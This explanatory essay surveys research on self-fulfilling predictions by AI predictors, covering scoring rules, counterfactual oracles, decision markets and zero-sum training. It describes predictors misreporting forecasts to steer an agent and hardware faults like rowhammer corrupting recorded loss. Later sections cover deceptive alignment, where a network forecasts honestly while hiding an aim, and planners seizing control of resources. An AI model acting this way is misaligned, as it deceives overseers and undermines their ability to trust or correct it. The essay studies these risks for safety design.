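The author later added a note retracting the argument. Suppose the system predicts the quarrel 70 per cent of the time and the reconciliation 30 per cent of the time, and each prediction always comes true. The training data will then contain 70 per cent quarrels and 30 per cent reconciliations. Training pushes the system to match those frequencies, and it already does, so the mixture doesn't change. If reconciliations are easier to describe in detail, the system will describe them better, but it won't predict them more often. The author still expected simpler self-fulfilling predictions to get more weight, because networks learn simple patterns more readily. The resulting predictions could look odd, but the system wouldn't be searching for the ones that score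 best.

The retraction depends on each prediction reliably causing its own outcome. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, described a case where this fails in a comment on *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* by John Maxwell (2019). If the system predicts A, then A happens 99 per cent of the time and B happens 1 per cent of the time. If it predicts B, then B always happens. The system learns only how often each outcome occurs, not that its predictions affect the outcome. In every round, some predictions of A lead to B but no predictions of B lead to A, so the system eventually predicts B every time. If each round of training copied the latest frequencies exactly, A's share would fall from 70 per cent to about 26 per cent in 100 rounds.

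When both predictions sometimes fail, the system can settle on a mixture. Suppose the newspaper's AI only announces "run" or "no run". A run follows 99 per cent of the first announcements and 5 per cent of the second. Let r be the share of days on which it announces a run. Training leaves r unchanged when:

r = 0.99r + 0.05(1 − r)

The solution is r = 5/6, so from any starting mixture the AI would end up announcing runs about 83 per cent of the time. That is much worse for depositors than the 30 per cent it might have started with, though training never compared the scores of the two announcements.

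Kosoy's case and the retraction are compatible. Unpredictable details within a quarrel don't affect the mixture, because they don't change how often quarrels occur. The mixture changes when a predicted quarrel turns into a reconciliation, or the reverse. Training on frequencies therefore favours predictions that reliably bring themselves about. With only two possible outcomes, these predictions usually also score better, and an observer might struggle to tell this drift from a deliberate search.

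### Does the predictor have to model itself?

In his essay, Maxwell questions whether a predictor would look for self-fulfilling predictions at all. He calls current learning algorithms "dualist" because they treat data about themselves like any other data. A predictor might learn that a machine in its world makes influential forecasts without learning that it is that machine. It also can't use its own answer as an input while still computing it.

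He contrasts this with a famous stock analyst who believes that a company's shares will stay overvalued. Before publishing, the analyst realises that this forecast would make investors sell, which would make it false. The analyst drops it and looks for a forecast that will still be right after people have read it. Maxwell argues that this search is an extra step that a predictor won't perform unless somebody builds it in.

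Evan Hubinger, whose work on predictive models assumes myopic cognition, replied that training favours simple networks. A network that has to predict its own behaviour could store the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes predictions and once in its model of the world. A simpler network would use one copy for both and so would identify itself with its model of itself. Maxwell answered that a network doesn't automatically have knowledge of its own workings, just as people don't know how brains work merely because they have them. Neither had an experiment to settle the point.

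Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found that he and Maxwell were imagining different training set-ups. Maxwell assumed a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, where a predictor gains nothing by considering its own influence, while Finnveden assumed a predictor that forecasts real events and learns from what happens afterwards. Finnveden expected such a predictor to find self-fulfilling predictions if its training tried changes and kept those that worked. Maxwell agreed that this could happen under reinforcement learning, but said he had been thinking of supervised learning. The results on stop-gradients support a distinction of this kind, except that supervised training on live outcomes can also reach a fixed point, though it does so without comparing how well different fixed points score.

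Demski added that people can help find a fixed point. Suppose someone often asks the machine what they will do next and then tends to do what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes slightly more regular, the machine learns the regularity, and its next predictions are easier to follow. Together they approach a fixed point, even though neither the person nor the learning algorithm is searching for one.

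Maxwell offered a prize for a clear account of how a predictor without self-awareness could still go wrong. The winner, a commenter called Bunthut, imagined a predictor that has only a rough theory of the box it runs in. The theory is that the box gives whichever self-fulfilling answer leads people to make the most paperclips. Someone asks the predictor how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. Their efforts to protect the records depend on the answer, so the predictor consults its theory of the box. Weak protection leads to more paper and more paperclips, so the theory implies that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability. The predictor gives that figure, which is correct because it is self-fulfilling. The box has now behaved as the theory said it would, although the predictor never recognised itself as the box and had no interest in paperclips.

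Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, gives three more routes:

- The predictor believes that some machine's forecasts always come true, and it revises its account of the future until that machine's forecast agrees with the events that follow it.
- The predictor simulates itself making a forecast, and that simulation contains another, until the innermost one fails for lack of computing power. Each layer then forecasts what would follow from the forecast of the layer inside it.
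- The operators ask the same question repeatedly, and each new forecast takes account of how people will react to the last one.

The second and third routes repeat the retraining calculation without any training. In the election example, if the innermost simulation forecasts zero, the next three layers give 20, 28 and 31.2 per cent. The third route also works with two predictors that have no self-knowledge, as long as each can see the other's forecasts.

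Nobody in the exchange tested any of these possible mechanisms on a trained model. In a later comment, Maxwell doubted that the first would always work, since making a forecast fit the events might require changing the events so that they no longer followed plausibly from the forecast. But the examples weaken his original argument considerably. A predictor can reach a self-fulfilling answer without identifying the answer as its own, so withholding information about itself isn't a complete remedy.

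### Changing the scoring rule

Most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes neither the forecaster nor the person who commissions the forecast can influence the event. Some researchers have tried to design rules that work without this assumption.

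Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with two outcomes, if the slope of f has a known bound, a designer can choose a proper scoring rule under which the forecast with the highest expected score is as close to accurate as desired. Their rule makes the penalty for a given error grow exponentially with the forecast, so that it exceeds what the forecaster could gain by changing the outcome.

The rule is hard to use, however. When the slope is at most 0.4 and the allowed error is 0.01 on the paper's distance measure, the rule penalizes the same small mistake about 110 times as heavily near a probability of two thirds as near one half. A network trained this way would learn very little about events with even odds. Every rule with such a guarantee has a similar imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

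Even where the rule works, either the highest or the lowest fixed point always gets the best score, so the predictor isn't indifferent between fixed points. In the bank example, the newspaper's AI would still have an incentive to give one of the extreme forecasts, and the designer would have to hope it was the calm one.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model with two outcomes and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate. Chan's results don't conflict with those of Oesterheld and colleagues, because his cover particular forms of influence, while they allow any response curve with a limited slope.

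### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Another approach keeps the scoring rule but applies it only to answers that nobody has read. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed this method, the counterfactual oracle, in 2017. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. After the oracle answers, a random device occasionally hides the answer from everyone until the outcome is known, and the oracle gets a score only on those occasions.

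Let h be the chance that the device hides the answer, and let q be the chance of a bank run when nobody reads a forecast. The expected Brier loss is:

h × [q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²]

The published figure p doesn't affect q, so a proper scoring rule again guarantees that p = q is the only best forecast. The oracle can't improve its score by starting a panic, because a panic can occur only when the oracle isn't being scored.

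The counterfactual oracle also suits warnings that people act on. Suppose a forecaster gives a town an 80 per cent chance of flooding, the town builds a barrier and the water stays out. Under ordinary scoring, that would be a bad forecast, with a Brier loss of 0.64. The counterfactual oracle is not penalised, because its task was to predict what would happen if nobody heard the warning.

The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, which can differ from what happens when people do read it. In the bank example, if the chance of a run is 10 per cent when nobody reads the forecast, the oracle's forecast is 10 per cent, and publishing it lowers the actual chance to 5. If the chance is already 85 per cent, publishing that figure raises it to 99. An accurate answer can therefore cause a run even though the oracle has no incentive to cause one.

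Training is slow as well. With one question a day and one answer in a hundred hidden, the oracle gets three or four scores a year. Hiding more answers would speed up training but make the oracle less useful. The hidden answers also have to stay hidden, because a leak would let the forecast affect its own outcome. A rival's similar forecast could have the same effect if the oracle's answer influenced that forecast.

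Maxwell's follow-up suggests a looser version, in which people ask the predictor what would happen if everyone ignored its forecast and those of any similar machine. They could then ask separately about particular actions. This doesn't require hiding any answers, but it depends on the predictor answering the hypothetical question well. Its designers could not directly train or check that ability without a record of forecasts that people had ignored.

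### Training on answers that are already settled

Postdiction is more practical because it needs no random device. Its questions are already settled, so the response curve f is flat and each question has only one fixed point, the correct probability. Even a policy-gradient method can't reward a self-fulfilling answer here.

The protection applies only during training. The archive of settled questions will contain old forecasts and the reactions to them, so the predictor may learn that forecasts affect what depositors do. But it has never had to give a forecast that accounts for its own effect, so its training doesn't determine whether it will predict what would happen if nobody read its forecast or move towards a fixed point by one of Maxwell's routes.

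A developer who keeps adding new results to the archive can also lose the protection gradually. If this month's outcomes partly reflect last month's published forecasts, each update is still postdiction on its own, but together the updates work like the retraining in the election example. To avoid this, the developer would have to leave out events that the predictor's forecasts might have influenced, and those events may be hard to identify when many people use the predictor.

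Postdiction might also leave open a physical side channel, an unintended route through the hardware. In a fault called rowhammer, a program that repeatedly reads one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighboring rows. A network's calculations could in principle trigger this fault and corrupt the stored answer or the recorded loss. The predictor would then seem correct even though the answer was settled before it began.

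Gradient training gives some protection against a predictor learning to cause memory faults that lower its recorded loss. The algorithm computes the gradient from the loss formula, which has no term for memory faults, so training doesn't steer the network towards causing them. A method that tries random changes and keeps those with the lowest recorded loss lacks this protection, because it would keep a change that corrupted the record as readily as one that improved the predictions.

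## When the agent chooses its actions by the predictions

A planner can avoid many self-fulfilling forecasts by asking conditional questions. For example, a central bank could ask how likely a run on a troubled bank would be if it lent to that bank, and how likely if it didn't, rather than just how likely a run is. If the central bank keeps the answers private, they can affect depositors only through its decision whether to lend, which each question already specifies.

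But the forecasts still influence which action the planner takes, and the planner can check only the forecast for that action. Suppose action A succeeds 60 per cent of the time and action B 5 per cent. The agent asks about both and takes the one with the higher forecast. The predictor's loss is the Brier score of its forecast for the action taken:

| Forecasts | Action taken | Expected loss | Chance of success |
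|---|---|---|---|
| A 60%, B 5% | A | 0.24 | 60% |
| A 1%, B 5% | B | 0.0475 | 5% |

The first loss is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², and the second is 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05². In the second row the forecast for A is 59 percentage points too low, but this error doesn't add to the predictor's loss because nobody tries A. The false report lowers the expected loss because B is almost certain to fail, while A could go either way. If A succeeded 99 per cent of the time, an honest report would give the lowest expected loss, about 0.01.

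### Misreporting and missing feedback

A predictor might put A at 1 per cent because its training rewards the false report. If a policy-gradient method tried both sets of forecasts, the false set would score better. As with the bank run, scoring each answer alone doesn't prevent this.

A predictor might also mistakenly give A a 1 per cent chance of success. The agent would then take B every time, B would succeed 5 per cent of the time as forecast, and the predictor would never get any evidence about A.

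A stop-gradient removes the incentive to steer the agent's choice, but the predictor still gets no feedback on the actions the agent doesn't take. Training treats the choice as fixed, so after the agent takes B, it adjusts only the forecast for B. It doesn't reinforce the low forecast for A because it led the agent to B, but it doesn't correct that forecast either, since only B's forecast enters the loss.

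The errors that persist are mostly underestimates. If the predictor gives action A a 90 per cent chance of success, the agent takes A and the results bring the forecast down to 60. If it gives B an 80 per cent chance, the agent takes B until repeated failures bring B's forecast below A's. B's forecast may then stay at 59 per cent, which is far too high but does no harm because the agent now takes A. But the agent may never try an action whose forecast is too low, so that forecast may never be corrected.

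In a neural network, the forecasts for A and B share parameters, so the predictor may learn about A from other situations in which somebody took a similar action. That could correct the mistake, but it isn't guaranteed to.

The incentive problem predates the AI literature on it. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule for a single expert can guarantee that the chosen action is really the best one. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it gives no bonus for success. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats their example, in which one action succeeds half the time and the other a quarter of the time. Under the log score, an honest expert expects a score of −0.69. An expert who gives the better action a 20 per cent chance of success, and is honest about the other, expects a higher score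 of −0.56, because the decision maker then takes the worse action.

A decision maker could abandon symmetry and reward the expert for success. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that, for a broad class of preferences, a decision maker can get a single expert to recommend the action the decision maker would most prefer. But a predictor trained this way would be rewarded for the agent's success, which separation is meant to prevent. The designers would also have to specify how good each outcome is. Hudson considers avoiding this difficulty the main attraction of symmetric rules.

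### Taking every action sometimes

Chen and colleagues studied the problem in decision markets, where several experts take turns revising a public forecast for each possible action. Robin Hanson, who proposed these markets in 1999, suggested paying experts for improving the forecast for the action taken and cancelling the bets on the other actions.

They show how this can go wrong with a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because it improved only the solar forecast. If the expert also falsely claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.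 In this case, the expert steers the company towards the action whose forecast had the largest error to correct.

Their solution has two parts. The decision maker gives every action some chance of being taken, and divides the score by that chance. Let r be the probability of taking A, and let L_A and L_B be the expected losses of the two forecasts when the agent takes the corresponding action. The expected weighted loss is:

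r × (L_A / r) + (1 − r) × (L_B / (1 − r)) = L_A + L_B

The probability r cancels, so the predictor can't gain by changing the agent's choice. In the original example, honest forecasts have a total loss of 0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875. Reporting A at 1 per cent raises L_A to 0.588 and the total to about 0.636. Both the weighting and the randomness are needed. If the agent took its less favoured action one time in a hundred but the scores were unweighted, the false report would have an expected loss of about 0.05, compared with 0.24 for honesty.

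Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each test. If students know that some questions are more likely to be graded, they will neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing the graded question's mark by its chance.

Unlike a stop-gradient, this method also supplies the missing feedback, since the agent sometimes tries A even when its predicted success is low. But the agent also sometimes takes B when its predictions favour A. With a 1 per cent chance of B, its success rate falls from 60 per cent to 59.45 per cent. That may be acceptable when failure means a lost sale, but not when B is a drug that would kill the patient.

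The agent can make the chance of taking B arbitrarily small, but the scores then become very noisy. If B has a 1 per cent chance of being taken, the forecast for B is 5 per cent and B succeeds, the weighted loss is 0.95² × 100, or about 90. Hudson points out that arbitrarily small probabilities need arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

In a decision market, every action must have some chance of being taken. If two experts disagree only about an action that the decision maker will never take, any given report has the same expected score for both of them, so no scoring rule can give each a strict reason to report their own belief. Chen and colleagues prove that a similar limit applies to almost all forecasts by a single expert.

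*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that the experts don't need to know the exact probabilities in advance, as long as they trust that every action has some chance of being taken. That trust may be hard to earn, because a decision maker who has seen the forecasts has an obvious reason to avoid an action that looks terrible.

*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies the same weighting to learning programs. In a contextual bandit problem, a learner sees a situation, picks one action and observes only that action's result, as in the choice between A and B.

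*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids randomising by scoring all the forecasts against a signal that the decision maker already has about each action, such as the result of a private test. The decision maker can then always take the action that looks best. How well this works depends on how informative the signal is. If the test result is uninformative about A, scoring forecasts against it won't teach the predictor anything useful about A.

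### Setting predictors against each other

Hudson gets around the 2010 result by using at least two predictors. Each forecasts the result of every action, and its score is its own accuracy on the action taken minus the average accuracy of the others. For two predictors and the Brier loss:

score of predictor 1 = loss of predictor 2 − loss of predictor 1

Predictor 2 gets the same number with the opposite sign, so the game is zero-sum. Steering the agent towards an easy question no longer helps a predictor, because the question is equally easy for its rival. If both predictors put A at 60 per cent and B at 5 per cent, both score zero whichever action the agent takes.

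When the predictors disagree, the agent in Hudson's main proof follows an "optimistic" rule. It uses the most favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best. If both predictors put A at 1 per cent, either can switch to the true 60 per cent. The agent then takes A, and the predictor that switched gains about 0.35 (0.588 − 0.24). If one predictor instead puts B at 90 per cent, the agent takes B, and the other predictor gains about 0.72 by reporting the true 5 per cent.

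In an equilibrium, no predictor can gain by changing only its own report. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the agent takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are true. Another theorem shows that among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Hudson concludes that designers are very unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident.

The guarantee is weaker for actions that the agent doesn't take, because predictors have no incentive to misreport those forecasts but little incentive to make them exact. An agent that wants accurate forecasts for several actions can choose randomly among those it would be content to take. Unlike the decision maker in Chen and colleagues' scheme, it never has to risk taking a disastrous action.

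The agent also has to describe its actions in enough detail. Hudson's example is a professor who asks about nearby restaurants but not the dishes. A predictor could still influence the meal by forecasting that the professor won't enjoy a certain restaurant, which could lead the professor to order something cheap there. More detailed descriptions reduce this influence but multiply the number of actions. Hudson shows that the agent can repeatedly split the set of actions in half without spoiling the incentives, so it can search 1,024 actions in ten comparisons.

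The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Without that assumption, a predictor can gain by misleading the agent. Suppose both predictors correctly give action A a 60 per cent chance of success. Action B succeeds half the time, but only the first predictor knows this, and its rival honestly puts B at 20 per cent. If the first predictor is also honest, the agent takes A and both score zero. If it reports 61 per cent for B, the agent takes B. The exaggeration adds 0.11² = 0.012 to the first predictor's loss, but the rival's mistake adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the rival's loss, so the first predictor gains about 0.08. Hudson leaves unequal information to future work, and considers it less of a concern when one model produces both forecasts.

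Hudson tested zero-sum training on an artificial problem with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. The simulated decision maker favoured actions with better predicted outcomes but gave every action some chance of being chosen. The gradient included the forecasts' effect on that choice, so ordinary training rewarded misreporting.

The ordinary predictor became very accurate about the actions the decision maker took. Its accuracy across all eight actions at first improved and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision maker did better. This happened both when the predictor competed against an identical copy and when one network produced two different forecasts through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of it.

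In a second experiment, Hudson tried to retrain a predictor that had already learned to misreport. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as a stop-gradient on the decision maker's choice, because the two methods produce nearly the same gradients. Competition between two different forecasts removed the misreporting faster, ended with higher accuracy and gave the decision maker better results. Hudson suspects that the decision maker tried a wider range of actions during this training. If so, the method reduced the lack of feedback on untried actions as well as the incentive to misreport.

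The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the decision rule and the number of competing forecasts, but they all come from the same kind of toy problem. The results suggest that a developer who can use a stop-gradient gains little from making a model compete against an identical copy. Zero-sum scores should matter more when something other than the gradient selects the forecasts. Hudson's examples include a trained model that searches for the answer with the best expected score, and selection among a population of models.

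### When the predictor can't see the action

Conditional forecasting also requires the predictor to be given the action somebody took. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Steven Byrnes describes a case where this information is missing. A learning algorithm receives a stock's price and news about the company, and people secretly watch its internal guesses. When it repeatedly predicts that the price will rise, they decide the stock is undervalued and buy it, which pushes the price up. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting against stocks.

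The algorithm's predictions of a rise therefore usually come true, while its predictions of a fall are often wrong, so it gradually stops predicting falls. This happens even though its training doesn't reward it for moving the market and each guess it learns from may be about a price that already exists.

Invented figures show why the drift goes one way. Suppose a stock rises on 40 per cent of days without these buyers and on 90 per cent with them, and they buy whenever the algorithm's estimate is above 50 per cent. Estimates of 40 and 90 per cent are then both self-fulfilling. A few lucky days can push the lower estimate above 50, and the buyers then arrive and the estimate climbs to 90. A much less likely run of bad days would be needed to bring it back below 50.

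Byrnes can't think of a catastrophe from this that doesn't sound far-fetched, but he expects it to be dangerous and is almost certain that nobody would want it. He suggests three ways to avoid it:

- Leave the model alone while it learns, then switch off learning permanently before studying what it knows.
- Look at its guesses, but don't act on them in any way that could affect its later data.
- Act on its guesses, but tell the model what you learned from them.

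With the last remedy, the algorithm can learn that the stock rises on 90 per cent of days when these people buy and on 40 per cent when they don't. Byrnes thinks this would normally happen anyway in an AI with a planner, because the world model has access to the planner's decisions. He would still apply the second remedy to the people who monitor the AI for safety. He admits that a model with access to the actions can make mistakes, especially early in training.

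Telling the predictor about the purchases turns its task back into the problem of A and B. If the buyers never buy stocks that it predicts will fall, it gets no feedback on what buying those stocks would do.

### Using predicted actions as real ones

Developers build some agents without a separate planner, by carrying out a predictor's predictions of what a capable agent would do next. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) study two ways this can fail even if the predictor fits its training data perfectly.

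Ortega and colleagues described one of these failures in 2021 and called it auto-suggestive delusion. Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with an expert trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and who always profits by buying before rises and selling before falls. A predictor is trained on records of the trades, which don't include the information the expert used. Since every purchase and every sale in the records made a profit, the predictor correctly predicts that the expert will profit whether the expert buys or sells.

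When the predictor imitates the expert, it can only guess whether to buy or sell, and it loses half the time. But it still predicts a profit, because it treats its own purchase as evidence that the stock was about to rise. Inferring earlier events from later ones is often sound. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of learning that you will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, which strongly implies it is already there. The predictor's inference fails because its guess, unlike the expert's trade, didn't depend on the hidden facts.

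Douglas and colleagues suggest that language models can make the same mistake. A model that is uncertain who wrote a paper might guess "Maxwell", then treat its own answer as evidence that Maxwell was the author and build on it in the next sentence.

The researchers tested this with a simulated padlock that opens when 15 switches match a secret code. Ten of the settings were the same in every game, and the other five were random. The predictor learned from experts who knew the whole code, so after setting the last five switches it predicted that the lock would open, even though those settings were guesses. The researchers then trained it further on its own attempts, including the failures. A measure of the gap between its predictions and the true chance of success, which is zero when they match, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its rate of finding the right code barely changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 per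 cent. The further training therefore corrected its predictions without revealing the hidden settings.

A separate planner wouldn't prevent this delusion. A predictor trained on the expert's trades would predict a profit whether the planner queried it about buying or selling. The predictor has plenty of feedback on both actions and no incentive to misreport, but it errs because the expert had a reason for each trade that the records leave out. Training on random trades would solve this, because they would carry no information about what the stock was going to do.

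Douglas and colleagues call the other failure predictor-policy incoherence. Their example is a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. A predictor learns from players who choose at random, so a quarter of its games start with a heart and win, and an eighth are three diamonds. A developer then asks it what a winning player would do first. The correct answer is a heart with probability two thirds, even though choosing three diamonds is the better strategy.

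The imitation avoids starting with a diamond because most of the players it learned from would not have followed it with two more. If it did start with a diamond, it would play diamonds in both remaining rounds, since a winning player could not have continued any other way. So it chooses its first card as if a worse player were going to choose the other two.

Retraining the predictor on the imitation's winning games fixes this. The imitation's chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, because a diamond start now always wins and a heart start wins only half the time. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to the best strategy in games with a finite number of situations, actions and steps, provided the original players sometimes tried every action.

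They tested this on noughts and crosses by training a small model on all 255,168 possible games, then asking it for winning moves against an opponent who played at random. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, two rounds of further training on its own games raised the model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second.

Douglas and colleagues measured incoherence by comparing the model's ordinary predictions with its predictions for a winning player. When the model moved first, this measure fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. The theory predicts a decline only in the long run, so this result doesn't contradict it, but the experiment gives stronger evidence that the model's play improved than that it became more coherent. The researchers left tests on full-scale language models to future work.

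A separate planner could avoid incoherence in the card game by getting predictions for whole plans. The predictor would predict that three diamonds always win, whoever plays them. This game has only eight plans to compare, but a game with thirty such choices would have more than a billion.

Training a predictor on games the agent played using its predictions doesn't necessarily end the separation between prediction and agency. A developer can maintain it by including the losses, labeling each game with its result and scoring the predictor only on accuracy. If the developer keeps only the winning games, as in the card example, the predictor's training data depends on the agent's success. In both cases, the predictor no longer learns from a fixed archive.

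Douglas and colleagues also see a possible use for these failures. A developer might keep a powerful model from acting effectively in dangerous areas by choosing training data that leaves it mistaken about what it can control or which long plans it could carry out.

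## Can a predictor acquire aims of its own?

Training adjusts a network according to its outputs, so an unwanted aim can survive as long as it doesn't make the outputs worse. For example, two networks could answer the newspaper's questions about banks with the same average loss of 0.60, where one only predicts and the other is an inner optimiser whose aim is for a certain bank to fail. The second network forecasts honestly for now because training would otherwise change it, which alignment researchers call deceptive alignment. Since the losses are equal, training doesn't favour the network that only predicts.

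Scoring each answer separately and training on settled questions both reduce what a predictor can gain by steering during training. Neither directly rules out the second network, because that network doesn't steer during training.

### Myopic training without myopic cognition

Ngo and Shah disagreed about approval feedback, but they agreed that myopic training wasn't especially likely to give a generally intelligent system myopic cognition. One reason is that an immediate score can depend on someone's guess about the distant future. Suppose a program adds features to an app, and each evening a manager scores the new feature by estimating how many customers it will attract over the next year. The program can raise today's score by working out what next year's customers will want. Training therefore rewards planning a year ahead, even though it counts only one day's score at a time.

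A predictor needs similar foresight to answer questions about next year. Foresight by itself is compatible with myopic cognition, which only requires that the system ignore the later effects of its own outputs. An astronomer can predict an eclipse decades ahead without planning to do anything about it. But a network that can work out the consequences of people's decisions has much of what it needs to work out the consequences of its own forecasts. Demski doubted that an inner optimiser could do this and still give myopic answers on all the training data.

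Hubinger has argued that myopic training could make a network look further ahead. Suppose the network that aims to make the bank fail considers only today's outcomes. It exaggerates today's forecast to start a run, which raises its loss from 0.60 to 0.70. If it also considered next year's outcomes, it would have a reason to forecast honestly until training ended, and its loss would fall back to 0.60. Training could lower the loss by the same amount by replacing the aim with accuracy, but that might take a larger change to the parameters.

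This scenario requires the network to become good at waiting before training removes its aim. A clumsy planner would sometimes think training was over when it wasn't, give a worse forecast and get a higher loss, so training would weaken the planning. Equal scores alone also don't show that training is likely to produce such a planner. A network that forecast honestly in training and printed only error messages afterwards would score just as well, yet hardly anyone expects training to produce one. The comparison is a little unfair to Hubinger, though, because a capable planner with almost any long-term aim could work out that it should wait, whereas no similar reasoning would lead a network to print error messages.

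Hubinger would like the predictor's objective to be only about its output. In Demski's notation, w(n, i) is how much weight the system's ith score should get when it chooses its nth output. Absolute myopia means that w(n, i) is 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise. A forecast that causes the bank run it predicts can satisfy this condition, because it raises its own score. Hubinger doesn't think absolute myopia is enough to prevent deceptive alignment either.

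He thinks a system can too easily become a full agent if its objective is about the state of the world. If the objective is about the system's own experience, the system might gather resources to run simulations of itself having that experience. A system whose only objective is to make its output the best prediction it can has no such reason to act. "Output" here has to mean the answer as the program's code defines it, because an objective about the electrical charges storing the answer would be about a piece of the world.

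Demski objected that anyone can rewrite a goal about the world as a goal about outputs. We could rate each forecast by its distance from the probability that the evidence supports, or by the number of bank failures we expect it to cause, and both ratings are functions of the forecast. Hubinger agreed, and said he wanted a function that doesn't pass through the output's consequences. That excludes the second rating but would still allow self-fulfilling forecasts, which worry him less as long as no deceptive system is choosing between them. But this requirement describes what designers want the network to compute, while the loss is calculated only from the forecasts it produces.

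### Does planning come free with prediction?

In 2021 Byrnes and Hubinger argued about whether a predictor trained only on settled data could acquire aims. Byrnes distinguishes between the effects a calculation has inside the computation and those it has through the outside world. When one step supplies a number to the next, the effect is inside the computation and would be the same if the computer ran in a sealed bunker. When a calculation warms the room or flips a bit in a faulty memory chip, the effect is outside the computation. Every step has some outside effects, but Byrnes asks whether they are the reason the step is there. A butterfly's wingbeat might lead to a tornado months later without the tornado being any part of why the butterfly flapped its wings.

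Byrnes thinks postdiction gives no reward for outside effects. He calls a behaviour rewarded if training can build it up gradually, with each increase in the behaviour lowering the loss. A network that begins to treat its own calculations as causes in the world gets no better at predicting the next word of text that has already been written. He therefore expects training to produce a network in which every step is there for its effects inside the computation, though he called this a low-confidence hunch. He was much more confident that such a network would be safe, in that it wouldn't seize computing power or resist an off switch except by a freak accident.

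Hubinger answered that a network may try to change the world even if training never selected it for doing so. He expects deceptive networks mainly because they are simple, and training tends to find simple networks. Byrnes said that simplicity might explain why training arrived at a network, but there would still be a reason for each step in it. Hubinger accepted this. Byrnes had ruled out outward-looking steps because nothing rewards them, and Hubinger's point was that this argument fails if simplicity can produce them anyway.

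Byrnes then questioned whether the deceptive network would be simpler. He compared a predictor with a robot that makes widgets. The robot has to substitute materials, negotiate with suppliers and repair itself, so it needs to plan, whatever its goal. The simplest network that does the job might attach this planning to a very simple goal, such as making its camera image all white, and make widgets only to achieve that goal. A predictor of settled data can score well without planning any actions, so Byrnes expects the simplest good predictor to leave such planning out.

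Byrnes saw a possible objection, that planning might not require separate machinery. It might arise from the ability to model the world and search for good strategies, which prediction needs anyway. He thought he would disagree with this, but he wasn't very certain. Hubinger confirmed that this was basically his objection.

Whether prediction needs planning machinery could greatly affect how likely a predictor is to acquire an aim, as a made-up calculation shows. Suppose a description of a network's knowledge takes a million bits, planning machinery takes 1,000 more, and an aim takes 20, and that each extra bit halves the chance that training finds the network. If prediction doesn't need the planning machinery, a predictor with planning and an aim is 2¹⁰²⁰ times less likely than one with neither. If prediction does need it, both networks have it and the factor falls to 2²⁰, or about a million.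 Even that difference could disappear if having an aim shortened the description of some other part of the network.

Hubinger's side of this seems more plausible for a strong predictor of text. A model that predicts the next move in a chess game or the next offer in a negotiation has to work out what a good planner would do. To predict reports of security flaws, it also has to understand how software can affect the machine it runs on. Byrnes accepted that a predictor could learn all this about other systems, but thought it might still treat its own calculations as separate from the world it describes. A network may therefore learn to plan by learning to predict, without ever applying that ability to its own outputs.

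### What a planner inside a predictor could learn

Michael Cohen, a co-author of both Scientist AI papers, and Marcus Hutter address this last step in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which answers a 2008 argument by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky argued that very good prediction may require decisions about what to think about next. Some part of the predictor would make these decisions with the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with control of the world's resources, so this part would try to take control.

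Cohen and Hutter reply that such a planner would first have to learn what its actions do. Its actions are choices about which calculation to run next, and it has observed only how those choices affect the prediction. Two models fit these observations. The smaller model covers effects inside the computation and stops when the answer comes out. The larger also covers effects on the computer and the rest of the Earth. The planner has never observed such effects, so it has no reason to prefer the larger model, and simplicity favours the smaller one.

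Cohen and Hutter argue that the larger model is more complex, even if a good predictor already models the Earth, including the computer. A model of the Earth describes only what the computer actually does. To choose between actions, the planner also has to predict what would happen if the computer did something else. The larger model therefore needs an extra rule for replacing the computer's state with each possible action.

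A hardware fault might one day give the planner evidence of the connection. But the first such fault would have to happen by accident, because a planner that has no information about the connection won't search for it, and engineers build computers to avoid such faults in normal use.

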